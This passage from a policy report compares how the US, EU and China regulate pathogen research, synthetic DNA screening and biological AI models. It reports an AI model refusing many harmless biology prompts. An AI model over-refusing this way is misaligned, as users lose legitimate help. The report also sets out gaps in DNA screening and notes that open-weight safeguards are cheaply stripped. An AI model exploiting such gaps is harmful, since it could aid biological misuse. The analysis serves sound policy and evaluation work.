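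Applicants to Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, must assess the ethical and security issues in their proposals, including possible misuse of the results. Experts look more closely at difficult cases, and the Commission can reject a project that is ethically unacceptable. The programme's regulation bars funding for some fields, such as human reproductive cloning, but not for gain-of-function research. Like the US policy, this review applies only to those seeking funding.

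The EU also restricts exports of biological materials and technology. Regulation (EU) 2021/821 requires a licence to export listed pathogens, some of their genetic material and the technology for producing them from the EU. It exempts basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, but the limits of the research exemption are uncertain. In 2012 the Dutch government insisted that Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, obtain an export licence before publishing a paper on how bird flu could become transmissible between mammals. Fouchier applied under protest and received the licence. A Dutch court later sided with the government, but in 2015 an appeal court set that ruling aside without deciding whether the paper had needed a licence.

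Both directives leave member states room to go further, and some have:

- Denmark requires a licence from its biosecurity centre to hold listed agents and certain related equipment.
- France requires authorisation from its medicines agency to make, hold or transfer listed micro-organisms and toxins.
- Germany relies more on self-regulation for the question of misuse. Its national academy, the Leopoldina, and its main research funder, the DFG, support ethics committees at universities and institutes, which advise researchers on security-relevant work.

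National law also sets the penalties. Two laboratories in the EU can therefore work under the same directives but face different questions about misuse and different penalties for ignoring them.

### China's Biosecurity Law and laboratory approvals

China has a broad statute and detailed rules for laboratories. The Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, forbids biotechnology research that endangers public health or damages ecosystems. It divides biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk, and leaves ministries to decide what belongs in each class. Only an organisation legally established in China may carry out high- or medium-risk work, and it must obtain approval or file the project with the authorities, as the rules require. Individuals may not set up a pathogen laboratory.

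The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the older laboratory rules in November 2004, months after the SARS virus had escaped from a laboratory in Beijing. They sort pathogens into four classes, from Class I, the most dangerous, to Class IV, the least dangerous, which is the reverse of Europe's order. Classes I and II count as "highly pathogenic", and only laboratories at the two highest levels of containment may work with them. Such a laboratory needs national accreditation and then approval for the particular experimental activity from the health or agriculture authorities, at provincial level or above. It must also report back to them on the work. The Biosecurity Law requires separate approval for experiments with pathogens that have never been found in China or that the country has declared eliminated.

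Chinese authorities consider the purpose of the work as well as the building, because the regulations require that purpose to comply with the ministries' rules. This gives officials more room to refuse an experiment than the EU directives do. Researchers may also find decisions harder to predict, because the regulations give them no public test like the seven American outcomes.

China separately requires institutions to conduct ethics reviews of research that involves people or laboratory animals, and of other work that carries ethical risks for health or the environment. The science ministry and nine other bodies brought these measures into force in December 2023. Activities on a short list need a second review by outside experts. The list includes the synthesis of new species with a major effect on human health, values or the environment, which could include some engineered microbes, depending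 on how officials interpret "species".

China also controls human genetic resources, meaning samples such as blood and tissue and the genetic data derived from them. Foreign organisations may not collect or store these resources in China, but they may use them in joint projects with a Chinese partner. International research generally needs approval from the National Health Commission, as does sending samples abroad. These rules protect privacy and national control over data rather than guard against dangerous pathogens, but they can determine whether a foreign laboratory may take part in infectious disease research.

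China's newest rules, State Council regulations in force since 1 May 2026, cover new biomedical technologies that act on human cells or molecules and are not yet in clinical use there, such as a new form of gene editing. Before testing such a technique in people, a hospital must have evidence from laboratory or animal studies, pass scientific and ethics reviews, and file the study with the health commission. The commission must approve the technique before hospitals can use it routinely. Trials of ordinary medicines and vaccines follow drug law instead. Laboratory work on a pathogen is outside the regulations unless the researchers go on to test a new technique in patients.

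Under China's Biosecurity Law, an organisation that conducts prohibited biotechnology research faces a fine of 1 million to 10 million yuan (about $143,000 to $1.43 million), or more if it made large illegal gains. Those responsible can be banned from working in the field for between ten years and life. The longest exclusion under the American policy is five years, and it applies only to federal funding.

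### One influenza project in three systems

Suppose a university team wants to know whether a highly pathogenic strain of bird flu could spread more easily between mammals. It plans to genetically alter the virus in a high-containment laboratory, study the result in animals, and test blood from local patients for existing immunity. The United States, the European Union and China would each treat the project differently.

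| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of the virus | Select agent | Risk group 3 | Class II |
| With public money | No federal funding if the work seeks greater transmissibility | Allowed with the authority's consent, plus the funder's own review | Allowed with the authorities' approval |
| With private money only | No general ban, but the laboratory must register | Same consent | Same approval |
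| Who judges the modified virus | The institution, then the agency and federal review body, if federal money is involved | The user, then the national authority | The institution, then the health or agriculture authorities |

In the United States, the team's application would probably be rejected because of its stated aim. Greater transmissibility is on the policy's list of outcomes, and a flu virus that spreads easily between mammals could have serious consequences for society. Wain-Hobson reads the policy as prohibiting experiments like Fouchier's. If the team compared natural strains instead of making genetic changes, it might need only a negative attestation. A project to modify a weakened strain for a vaccine would go to the federal review body if experts saw a small but real chance that the changes would restore the virus's ability to spread.

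The team could also look for a private sponsor. The team's university would then have to report the experiment every year, and the Select Agent Program would still require registration, vetted staff and secure premises. But that program's list of restricted experiments does not include making the virus more transmissible, so the team might not need federal approval for the experiment itself.

In an EU country, the employer would have to notify the authority if the laboratory had not used such agents before. The genetic changes would probably put the project in class 3, or in class 4 if the assessment found that the altered virus could be much more dangerous than the original. Either way, the team could not start without written consent. In Denmark or France, it would also need the national licence to hold the virus. If the team applied for Horizon Europe funding, reviewers would ask how the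 results might be misused. It might also need an export licence before sending the virus or detailed methods to a partner outside the EU.

In China, the team would need an accredited laboratory and approval for the experiment from the health or agriculture authorities. An ethics committee would review the animal work and the use of patients' blood, and might send the plan to outside experts if it regarded the altered virus as a new species. The 2026 rules on biomedical technologies would not apply, because the team would not be testing a new technique in people.

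A joint American and Chinese version of the project would be subject to both countries' rules. If the United States lists China as a country of concern, no federal agency could fund the part of the project in China, even if the team only tested blood and did not modify the virus. The American partner could pay with private money, but the Chinese partner would have to collect the samples, and the partners would generally need the health commission's approval to study them together.

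## Who has to screen orders for synthetic DNA?

By October 2027, anyone who receives US federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that screen orders. No general federal rule requires suppliers to screen orders from other customers. The European Union has only proposed common rules, and China has no mandatory national screening. Many suppliers screen anyway, at their own expense, and some are asking for a law requiring their competitors to do the same.

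### How a supplier screens an order

In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes screening from the point of view of a company that sells synthetic DNA. The company usually starts by comparing the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a sequence of concern, it looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

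The sequence check cannot settle a case alone, because people who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests need parts of dangerous pathogens. Suppose two customers order the same gene from a dangerous virus. One is a university virologist whose institution confirms the project. The other names no institution and will not explain the order. The software should flag both orders, and a reviewer at the supplier would normally approve the first and refuse the second. The supplier might also report the second customer to the authorities. If the supplier keeps good records, investigators can find out who ordered a sequence even if a problem emerges years later.

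Earlier federal guidance extended the customer check beyond the original buyer. A companion guide from ASPR recommends that customers, suppliers and other vendors verify everyone who receives a sequence of concern, including any laboratory that gets it from another laboratory, and keep records of each transfer.

Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away. Gammack complains that a competitor that skips screening may win the order instead.

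### From voluntary checks to a funding condition

Screening began as a private initiative. In 2002 scientists reported that they had chemically synthesised poliovirus, and companies and other private bodies began looking for ways to prevent misuse (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026). By the mid-2000s private developers had written screening software that gene synthesis companies could choose to use. An industry consortium later agreed a common protocol, but Gammack calls the arrangement "largely an honor system" because members depend on one another to comply.

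The Biden administration tried to strengthen it with a funding condition. A framework released on 29 April 2024 required recipients of federal life sciences money to buy synthetic nucleic acids and benchtop synthesizers only from companies that followed it, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The framework relied on those companies to attest to their own compliance.

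The framework lost its legal basis in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the Biden executive order on AI that it rested on, as Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *For Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers* explains. In May 2025 Trump's Executive Order 14292, which also led to the new policy on dangerous gain-of-function research, told agencies to revise or replace the framework. The agencies took 18 months, which was 15 months longer than the order allowed.

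### What NSTM-6 requires

The White House issued the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), on 5 November 2026. It takes effect in stages over 340 days, ending on 11 October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its terms in detail.

Recipients and subrecipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". A subrecipient is an organisation that gets its share of a grant through another, such as a small college working on a large university's project. To qualify, a supplier must:

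- put orders of 50 nucleotides or more through a screener verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency;
- verify its customers;
- report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

A nucleotide is a single "letter" of DNA or RNA. A cell reads a gene three letters at a time, and each group of three stands for one building block of a protein, so 50 letters can specify at most 16 complete building blocks, while most proteins have hundreds. The 50-nucleotide threshold therefore covers fragments far shorter than a typical gene, and is a quarter of the 200-nucleotide threshold the 2024 framework started with. A lower threshold brings more orders into screening, but it also makes screening harder, because a short sequence is more likely to occur in both a pathogen and its harmless relatives. If the screener cannot tell the two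 apart, staff have to clear more false alarms.

NIST will write the standards for screening and customer verification, and maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. It will also "red-team" screeners and suppliers by simulating attempts to get past their controls. This testing is probably the policy's biggest improvement on the 2024 framework, which relied on self-attestation, so a careless supplier could sincerely but wrongly declare that its checks worked.

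The verified screener will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier will report concerns that it cannot resolve. Officials could notice a pattern that no single supplier would see. They may also receive many reports about ordinary vaccine research, because a flag means only that a sequence needs attention. NIST is to standardise when and how reports are made, and those rules will largely determine whether the FBI gets a manageable number of useful reports.

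### Benchtop machines

Screening the buyer when a benchtop synthesizer is sold does not cover what the buyer later makes with it. The 2024 framework already applied to sales of these machines. NSTM-6 also regulates their use by requiring new machines to reject any job that a verified screener has not authorised. These machines may work offline only to a limited extent and under conditions that NIST has verified.

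The policy does little about older machines. Gigi Gronvall, the Johns Hopkins biosecurity expert, points out that it encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs but does not require them to (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese newspaper report that draws on an article in *Science*). Few people seem to be working on the problem. Writing on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds work on DNA security, Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) say they know of nobody who works full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers (*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

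### Penalties for the buyer

The penalties resemble those in the July policy on high-risk research: immediate loss of funding, up to five years' ineligibility and possible claims under the False Claims Act.

These penalties fall on the buyer, although the supplier does the screening. A supplier that loses its certification loses its federally funded customers, but nothing in NTI's account suggests that the government could fine it for not screening. Under NSTM-6, one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. This gives universities a strong reason to check which suppliers their staff use, and a cautious university may well programme its purchasing system to reject uncertified ones.

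### Who remains outside the policy

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from a supplier that does not screen. The policy says agencies should implement it in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI found no enforcement mechanism for this.

The effect on other customers depends on each supplier's mix of customers. A company that makes half its sales to federally funded universities can hardly give up certification, and may find it simpler to screen every order the same way, though NTI notes that nothing requires this. A company that sells only to private customers has little to gain from certification and would take on costs that its rivals avoid. According to the policy's preamble, responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards.

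Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, welcomes the policy as a start and thinks it will make misuse harder. But he considers some of its key terms too vague and is concerned about how it treats short sequences. He hopes it will lead companies to screen all their customers, and expects it to create much extra work for biosafety officers at research institutions.

Gronvall objects that the policy applies only in the United States and focuses on synthetic DNA, although biologists can alter organisms in other ways. Gronvall accepts that screening is necessary but sees it as one tool among many, and would spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness. That is a good reason not to rely on screening alone, but it is not an argument against screening, which costs the government little compared with preparing hospitals for a pandemic.

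Gronvall's point about geography may be too pessimistic. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security argued before the policy came out that American market-access rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would adopt it to keep American customers. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) also recommends using federal procurement. A procurement rule could reach companies that sell to the government but take no research grants, without a new statute for the whole market.

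Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts whether NIST will have the money to do so much work so quickly. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". If the agency falls behind, laboratories could have few certified suppliers in October 2027, and the government would have to postpone the requirement or accept delays to research.

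A later administration could also revise the policy, as this one revised its predecessor's. NSTM-6 provides for a review at least every four years. A supplier deciding whether to invest in better screening therefore cannot be sure the requirement will remain after the next election.

### What the bills would change

Congress could regulate gene synthesis providers directly. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) on 29 January 2026. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, it would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require providers to screen orders and customers. The bill would also create a "sandbox" at NIST for testing biosecurity tools, and require the executive branch to assess its existing biosecurity powers and begin filling the gaps within current law.

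Suppliers would have to apply the same check to every customer's order, whether it came from a private company or a university. The Commerce Secretary would set the list of sequences of concern after consulting other agencies, industry and researchers. Violations would carry penalties of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations, according to the bill's text quoted in Fleetwood's *Congress Introduces Bill to Federally Control DNA Used to Create Pandemic Pathogens*.

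Fleetwood, who opposes the bill, objects that it would give the government authority over sequences that scientists need for vaccines as well as those that could make a pathogen. Some sequences do fall into both groups, and a slow or overcautious system could hold up urgent work in an outbreak. But providers could still sell these sequences after screening the orders, so the virologist in the earlier example would still get the gene. The risk of delay is a reason to make customer checks quick and give customers a clear way to contest a refusal.

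The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. NTI sees strengths in both and wants their sponsors to combine them. Its preferred version would:

- cover every provider, reseller and benchtop manufacturer, including their sales to foreign customers;
- give the Commerce Department a year to issue binding rules, and require a review every two years;
- authorise NIST to test screeners, including against sequences designed with AI.

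These are NTI's recommendations, and the final wording of any combined bill could differ. Any bills the present Congress has not passed will lapse when it ends on 3 January 2027. NTI is already aiming for enactment early in the next Congress, which would require reintroducing the legislation.

Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined Nobel laureates, national security experts from both parties and leaders of American DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter calling for it. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped organise the letter, describes it in its paper *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

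The manufacturers have a commercial interest in a screening law, because they already pay for screening and the law would impose the same cost on cheaper competitors. The law would also close the gap in NSTM-6, so their interest does not make them wrong. But Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself, among the main risks. Established companies might, for example, favour certification procedures that a new supplier could not afford. Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030 include keeping genetic material cheap and easy to obtain for legitimate customers, which a good statute would also have to do.

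California is considering Assembly Bill 1864, which would impose requirements within the state similar to those in S. 3741, according to Gammack. An earlier California law applies only to the California State University, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key Policies* notes, so a statewide duty on suppliers would be a large extension. Gammack welcomes the effort but prefers a national law, because differing state rules would be hard to administer and DNA crosses state lines easily. A state law could still be useful in the meantime if it followed NIST's standards, since suppliers could then meet state and federal requirements with one system.

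### The proposed EU Biotech Act

The European Commission proposed common EU screening rules on 16 December 2025 as part of the *European Biotech Act* (2025), a much larger law to support the biotechnology industry. The proposal's explanatory memorandum describes national screening rules as "divergent or absent", which it says leads to higher compliance costs, unfair competition between suppliers and weaker prevention of misuse.

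The proposal's biosecurity measures cover biotechnology "products of concern", which the memorandum describes as products with "significant potential for misuse", such as the synthetic DNA of dangerous pathogens. NSTM-6 instead names two kinds of product, nucleic acids and the machines that make them, and sets a minimum length. A category based on potential for misuse can include new products more easily. But suppliers need to know in advance what it covers, so its value depends on precise technical definitions and on how quickly officials can update them.

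The proposal is for a regulation, so suppliers in France and Germany would have the same basic duties. These would apply whether customers used public or private money, which would avoid the gap that NSTM-6 leaves in the United States.

The Commission limited this first proposal for the act to health biotechnology, which it defines as human medical, veterinary, pharmaceutical and plant-health uses, and said it would address the wider sector in 2026. DNA suppliers also sell to firms that engineer microbes to make enzymes or chemicals, and the act's general scope could create doubt about whether those orders must be screened. The same sequence is equally dangerous whichever kind of firm orders it, so the final text needs to state clearly that the screening duty does not depend on the customer's industry.

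Alongside the regulation, the Commission proposed a directive that would change EU law on genetically modified organisms but would not create the screening duties.

The regulation is still a proposal. The Commission sent it to the Council, which represents the member states' governments, in December 2025. Under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, the European Parliament and the Council must agree on the same text before it can become law. Either can seek changes to the definition of products of concern, suppliers' duties and the penalties. Until they agree, a supplier's obligations depend on the country where it operates.

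### China's position

China has no nationwide rule requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders or customers. Ministries could base one on provisions of the country's Biosecurity Law, which already requires approval for much research on dangerous pathogens.

Article 39 provides for tracing important equipment and "special biological agents" that affect biosecurity. Anyone who buys or imports an item on the official control list must register it and file the purchase with the authorities, and individuals may not buy or possess such items. If the list named benchtop synthesizers, the government would know which institutions owned them. Listing sequences of concern would be harder, because officials would first have to decide whether a piece of DNA counts as a biological agent. Registration would also identify only the buyer, so a rule modelled on NSTM-6 would have to add a check on each sequence.

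Article 62 requires government departments to publish lists of organisms, toxins, equipment and technology that could be used for bioterrorism or biological weapons, and to strengthen supervision of them. This could support a rule requiring suppliers to refuse or report suspicious orders. But the article does not specify what length of sequence a company should check, how it should verify a customer or whom it should call. Ministries would need to write those details into a regulation or a mandatory standard before officials could enforce them consistently.

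GenScript, a large DNA manufacturer with major operations in Nanjing, screens orders voluntarily, according to EIN Presswire's *Experts call on Agriculture Minister to close AI-enabled biosecurity gap* (2026). The company can therefore change the practice without breaking a screening law, and smaller Chinese suppliers are not obliged to do the same.

NSTM-6 may soon put more pressure on such a company than Chinese law does. A Chinese supplier would need certification and a NIST-verified screener to sell synthetic DNA to American laboratories with federal life sciences funding, but not to sell it to a laboratory in Shanghai. Some Chinese suppliers might apply the American standard to all their customers for convenience, while those with no American business would have no reason to.

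A country could also restrict imports of synthetic DNA. In May 2026 more than 120 people, including experts in AI and biosecurity, asked Australia's agriculture minister to block synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that do not screen orders. They argued that the minister could do this by changing the conditions on import permits, without new legislation. The United States, the EU or China could in principle adopt a similar rule, but it would not cover DNA made and sold domestically.

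### The rules compared

The table shows the position in December 2026. The American column describes NSTM-6 as it will apply once it is in full force.

| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered parties | Recipients and subrecipients of federal life sciences funding, who must use certified suppliers | No EU-wide duty; national rules differ or do not exist | No national duty |
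| Threshold | 50 nucleotides | None EU-wide | None |
| Verification | NIST verifies screeners and tests suppliers | None EU-wide | None; some suppliers screen voluntarily |
| Reporting | Screeners report flagged orders to federal authorities; suppliers report unresolved concerns | No EU-wide screening duty | No national screening duty |
| Penalty | Loss of funding, up to five years' ineligibility and possible fraud claims | None EU-wide for failing to screen | None specifically for failing to screen |
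| Possible route to a wider rule | S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | The proposed Biotech Act | Control lists and regulations under the Biosecurity Law |

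## Which rules cover AI that could help make pathogens?

AI laws in California and the European Union require developers of the largest general-purpose models to consider whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Laws on biological research apply once somebody works with an organism. Neither set of laws usually covers a small AI model that designs proteins or genomes, because it needs too little computing power to meet the thresholds in AI law and publishing it involves no laboratory work. In all three jurisdictions, a university could probably put such a model online for anyone to download without first testing it for dangerous uses.

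### Chat models and biological design tools

ESM3, a biological design tool from the company EvolutionaryScale, is a family of models trained on proteins' amino acid chains, three-dimensional shapes and biological functions. A user supplies whatever is known, such as part of the chain and a desired function, and the model fills in the rest (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026, *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*). Developers can train a chat model to refuse dangerous requests, but models like ESM3 cannot recognise a user's intent or refuse a request, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Most of the protection therefore has to come from outside the model, for example from limits on who can use it.

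Many of these tools are freely available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rated 23 per cent of the best-performing biological tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5 per cent of those were fully open, according to the summary *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026).

Researchers disagree about how much danger the tools add. Qureshi and colleagues judge that ESM3 could make easier four of the seven steps towards a biological attack, but they describe their ratings as subjective and have not tested them. They also cite researchers who think today's tools are unlikely to increase the real-world risk.

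The line between the two kinds of model is becoming less clear. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, said in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that AI agents could greatly reduce the expertise needed to use biological tools. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), which tested how well language models use protein design tools, found that the leading models matched or exceeded human experts at reasoning and interpretation. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models could design proteins using only reasoning and ordinary code, and that the latest ones matched or outperformed specialised models on most of the computer-based tests.

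AI law is starting to cover some protein design because the largest general-purpose models can now do it. But a user can also connect a regulated chat model to an unregulated design tool, and then probably only the chat model's developer has had to consider what the combination could do.

### How AI rules describe biological risk

California's SB 53, the EU's Code of Practice and China's AI Safety Governance Framework all mention biological weapons, but they set different expectations for developers.

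| | California, SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | China's framework (version 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk | "Expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a biological weapon | Helping people make or use a biological weapon | Loss of control over knowledge of biological weapons |
| Who should act | Large developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Signatories with systemic-risk models, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Developers generally |
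| What they should do | Publish and follow their own plan for assessing and reducing the risk | Assess and reduce the risk, justify the release to the AI Office, and hold back a model if the risk is unacceptable | Keep sensitive weapons data out of training |
| Binding? | Yes | The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act's underlying duties are binding | No |

SB 53's wording suits a chat model better than a design tool. A protein model returns a sequence or a shape and gives no advice, so lawyers could argue about whether its output counts as "expert-level assistance". The question hardly arises at present, because design tools are far below the computing threshold. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

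The EU's requirements are stricter, but they still leave much to the developer. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026 by the research organisation GovAI, finds that companies use different methods, points of comparison and report formats, so the AI Office cannot easily tell whether one company's model is more dangerous than another's. Companies also consider trusted access programmes less consistently, though these can change a model's biological risk. GovAI recommends a standard format for reporting how much a model helps with biological tasks, and a specified response for each level of dangerous ability. Some of its proposals would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

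Version 2.0 of China's framework warned that extremists could exploit AI to "design, manufacture, synthesize and use" such weapons, as quoted by China Daily. But both that version and version 3.0 are only guidance.

### The US exemption for computational research

The US policy of July 2026 bars federal funding for experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, but it allows researchers to develop biological models and software, and to use them to design new forms of biological agents, if the work is done entirely on a computer and doesn't involve an entity of concern. The policy's other restrictions apply once a proposal includes plans to create or modify the agent itself.

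A team could therefore use a federal grant to build and publish software that predicts how a virus might evolve. If the team then asked for money to make one of the predicted viruses, the funding agency would have to treat the proposal like one for any other experiment on a dangerous agent.

Computational teams probably have to sign the policy's written attestation, because the policy counts bioinformatics (the analysis of biological data by computer) as life sciences research. The ban on funding work that involves entities of concern also applies, even if nobody handles an organism. Whether an agency can fund a computational project therefore depends on who does the work and where, not on how dangerous the resulting design could be.

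The exemption is defensible because scientists use the same software to develop vaccines, and a harmful design cannot infect anyone until somebody makes it, at which point laboratory rules and DNA screening may apply. But a researcher can send a design to a privately funded or foreign laboratory, where the US funding policy does not apply. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* argues for extending oversight to the computational design of pathogens.

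In the United States, President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report on models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological data was a thousandth of the threshold for other models, according to NTI's *Risky Business*. The requirement ended when President Trump revoked the order.

The new policy instead requires the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments that combine AI and biology, including purely computational research. The policy gives the group no power to review a model or delay its release, and no deadline to report. Its findings could still influence the policy, which the office must review at least every four years, taking new technology into account.

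### The EU's language test

In the EU, a biological model can fall outside the AI Act however much computing power its developer used. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose only if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. "Language" here seems to mean human language, and a protein model produces amino acid sequences. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3. Hopkins described the same gap earlier in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law* (2025).

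The act itself is less clear than the guidelines. One of its recitals suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, counts as general-purpose. The act also lists biological sequences among the types of input and output that the Commission should consider when deciding whether a model poses systemic risk. Legislators evidently had biological models in mind, but the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk only if it is already general-purpose.

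The Commission could broaden its guidelines without anyone else's approval, but the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. Qureshi and colleagues suggest amending the act so that the Commission could designate a dangerous specialised model directly. An amendment would be more legally secure but would require a full legislative procedure.

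The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would create a biosecurity advisory group whose work would include AI models. Its advice could help officials decide which biological models need attention, but only a binding rule could require a model to be tested or withheld. Under the AI Act, a scientific panel can already alert the Commission to dangerous general-purpose models. The new group could therefore be most useful for biological design tools that do not count as general-purpose.

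### What tests of the safeguards found

Safeguards vary widely even among chat models. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models from ten American, Chinese and European developers. Fifteen specialists wrote 398 prompts that a model should refuse and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. The researchers gave each model every prompt ten times, and a panel of three AI models judged most of the responses.

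Claude Sonnet 4.6, a closed American model, refused 96.4 per cent of the dangerous prompts, while an older open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek refused 5.6 per cent. The best open-weight model, the American GPT-oss 120B from OpenAI, refused 47.1 per cent, and the best Chinese open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, refused 33.4 per cent. Google's Gemini 2.5 models, which are closed, refused only about 9 to 12 per cent, so keeping the weights private does not guarantee strong safeguards.

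Caution led some models to refuse harmless prompts. Most answered more than 98 per cent of them, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3 per cent, mostly refusing questions close to the boundary of what is dangerous. Refusal rates also changed quickly. Between May and a repeat test in July, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose by 28 percentage points and GPT-5.5's fell by 15. A regulator that tested a hosted model only once, before release, could soon have an outdated result.

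The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared American and Chinese models more directly. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June, and about as capable overall as a leading American model released six months earlier. GLM-5.2 answered a private set of sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models.

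CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters switched on, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may add to its hosted service. The GLM-5.2 results are therefore a fair measure of what someone who downloads the weights could get, but a weaker guide to what Z.ai's own customers see.

Neither test measured whether the answers were correct or would help someone in a laboratory. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving across the models it monitors. But one permissive model can undermine the safeguards of all the others. In the BioTIER test, the most permissive model answered 95 per cent of the questions that every model should have refused.

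### Why regulators cannot recall a released model

If the Commission orders the recall of an open-weight model, the provider can remove the files from its own page but cannot delete copies people have already downloaded. A fine would not make those copies safer either.

Built-in refusals offer little protection once a model's weights are released. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the researcher Steph Guerra says that the open-weight models her team tested were about as capable as frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was cheap and easy.

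One way developers can try to make a model safer before publishing it is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) tested this on protein models. It found that filtering reduced the targeted ability and left others largely intact, but that further training could sometimes restore that ability. Filtering may therefore make misuse harder without ruling it out.

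Developers can also publish only part of a model family. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes deciding how openly to release each model according to its demonstrated safety. EvolutionaryScale does something similar with ESM3. Anyone can download the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, but the two larger ones are available only through a hosted service with safety filters. This gives the company some control over its most capable models, though outside scientists cannot inspect or adapt them as freely. No law in the three jurisdictions specifically requires developers to restrict protein models in this way.

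### A university's protein model

Suppose a university trains a protein model the size of the smallest ESM3, on 771 billion tokens, and publishes the weights. The case is realistic: in May 2026 the research organisation Biohub (2026) released protein models free to scientists everywhere. The standard approximation for training computation gives:

6 × (1.4 × 10⁹) × (7.71 × 10¹¹) ≈ 6.5 × 10²¹ operations

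That is about a fifteenth of the 10²³ operations in the Commission's guidelines and less than a ten-thousandth of California's threshold. (Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations for the smallest ESM3, but that figure is about 165 times too high for a model of this size and probably refers to the largest version.) To bring this model under the guidelines, the Commission would therefore have to drop the EU's language test and either lower the computing threshold for biological models or judge them by their abilities.

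SB 53 does not apply to the university, even if it is in California and its revenue exceeds $500 million. The project may receive federal money unless an entity of concern is involved, but the lead researcher would probably have to sign the attestation.

A university in the EU would have no duties under the AI Act as the Commission now interprets it. The act's exclusion for models developed solely for scientific research might also apply. The EU's export control list does not currently include biological AI models. If Horizon Europe funded the work, the applicants would have to consider possible misuse of the results, so the funder might examine a risk that AI law does not cover.

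In China, the Interim Measures would probably not apply to a university that only publishes weights. If the university also offered the model through a public website, the Measures might apply, because they cover "other content" as well as text and images. Even then, the university would have to file a security assessment only if the service could influence public opinion, which is unlikely for a protein tool. The draft export controls could also require a licence if the model contained a listed technology.

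The duties increase once somebody uses the model to design a virus and wants to make it.

| | Publishing the model | Making a dangerous virus designed with it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No safety test; probably an attestation if federally funded | Federal funding ban or review; with private money, registration if the virus is a listed agent |
| European Union | No AI Act duties under current guidelines; ethics review if Horizon Europe pays | Risk assessment, and official consent for high-risk work |
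| China | Probably no binding duty; voluntary guidance | Accredited laboratory and official approval if the virus is classed as highly pathogenic |

The person who makes the virus may have no connection to the university. They would usually need to order synthetic DNA, so a supplier that screens its orders could be the first to check the design.

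## What do divergent rules cost companies and researchers?

A company that follows three sets of rules pays for the safety work they require and for the extra work caused by their differences. Common rules could eliminate only the extra work. Most published figures measure the cost of having rules at all, or combine it with the cost of the differences. There seems to be no reliable public estimate of what the differences between California's, the EU's and China's rules cost a frontier AI developer.

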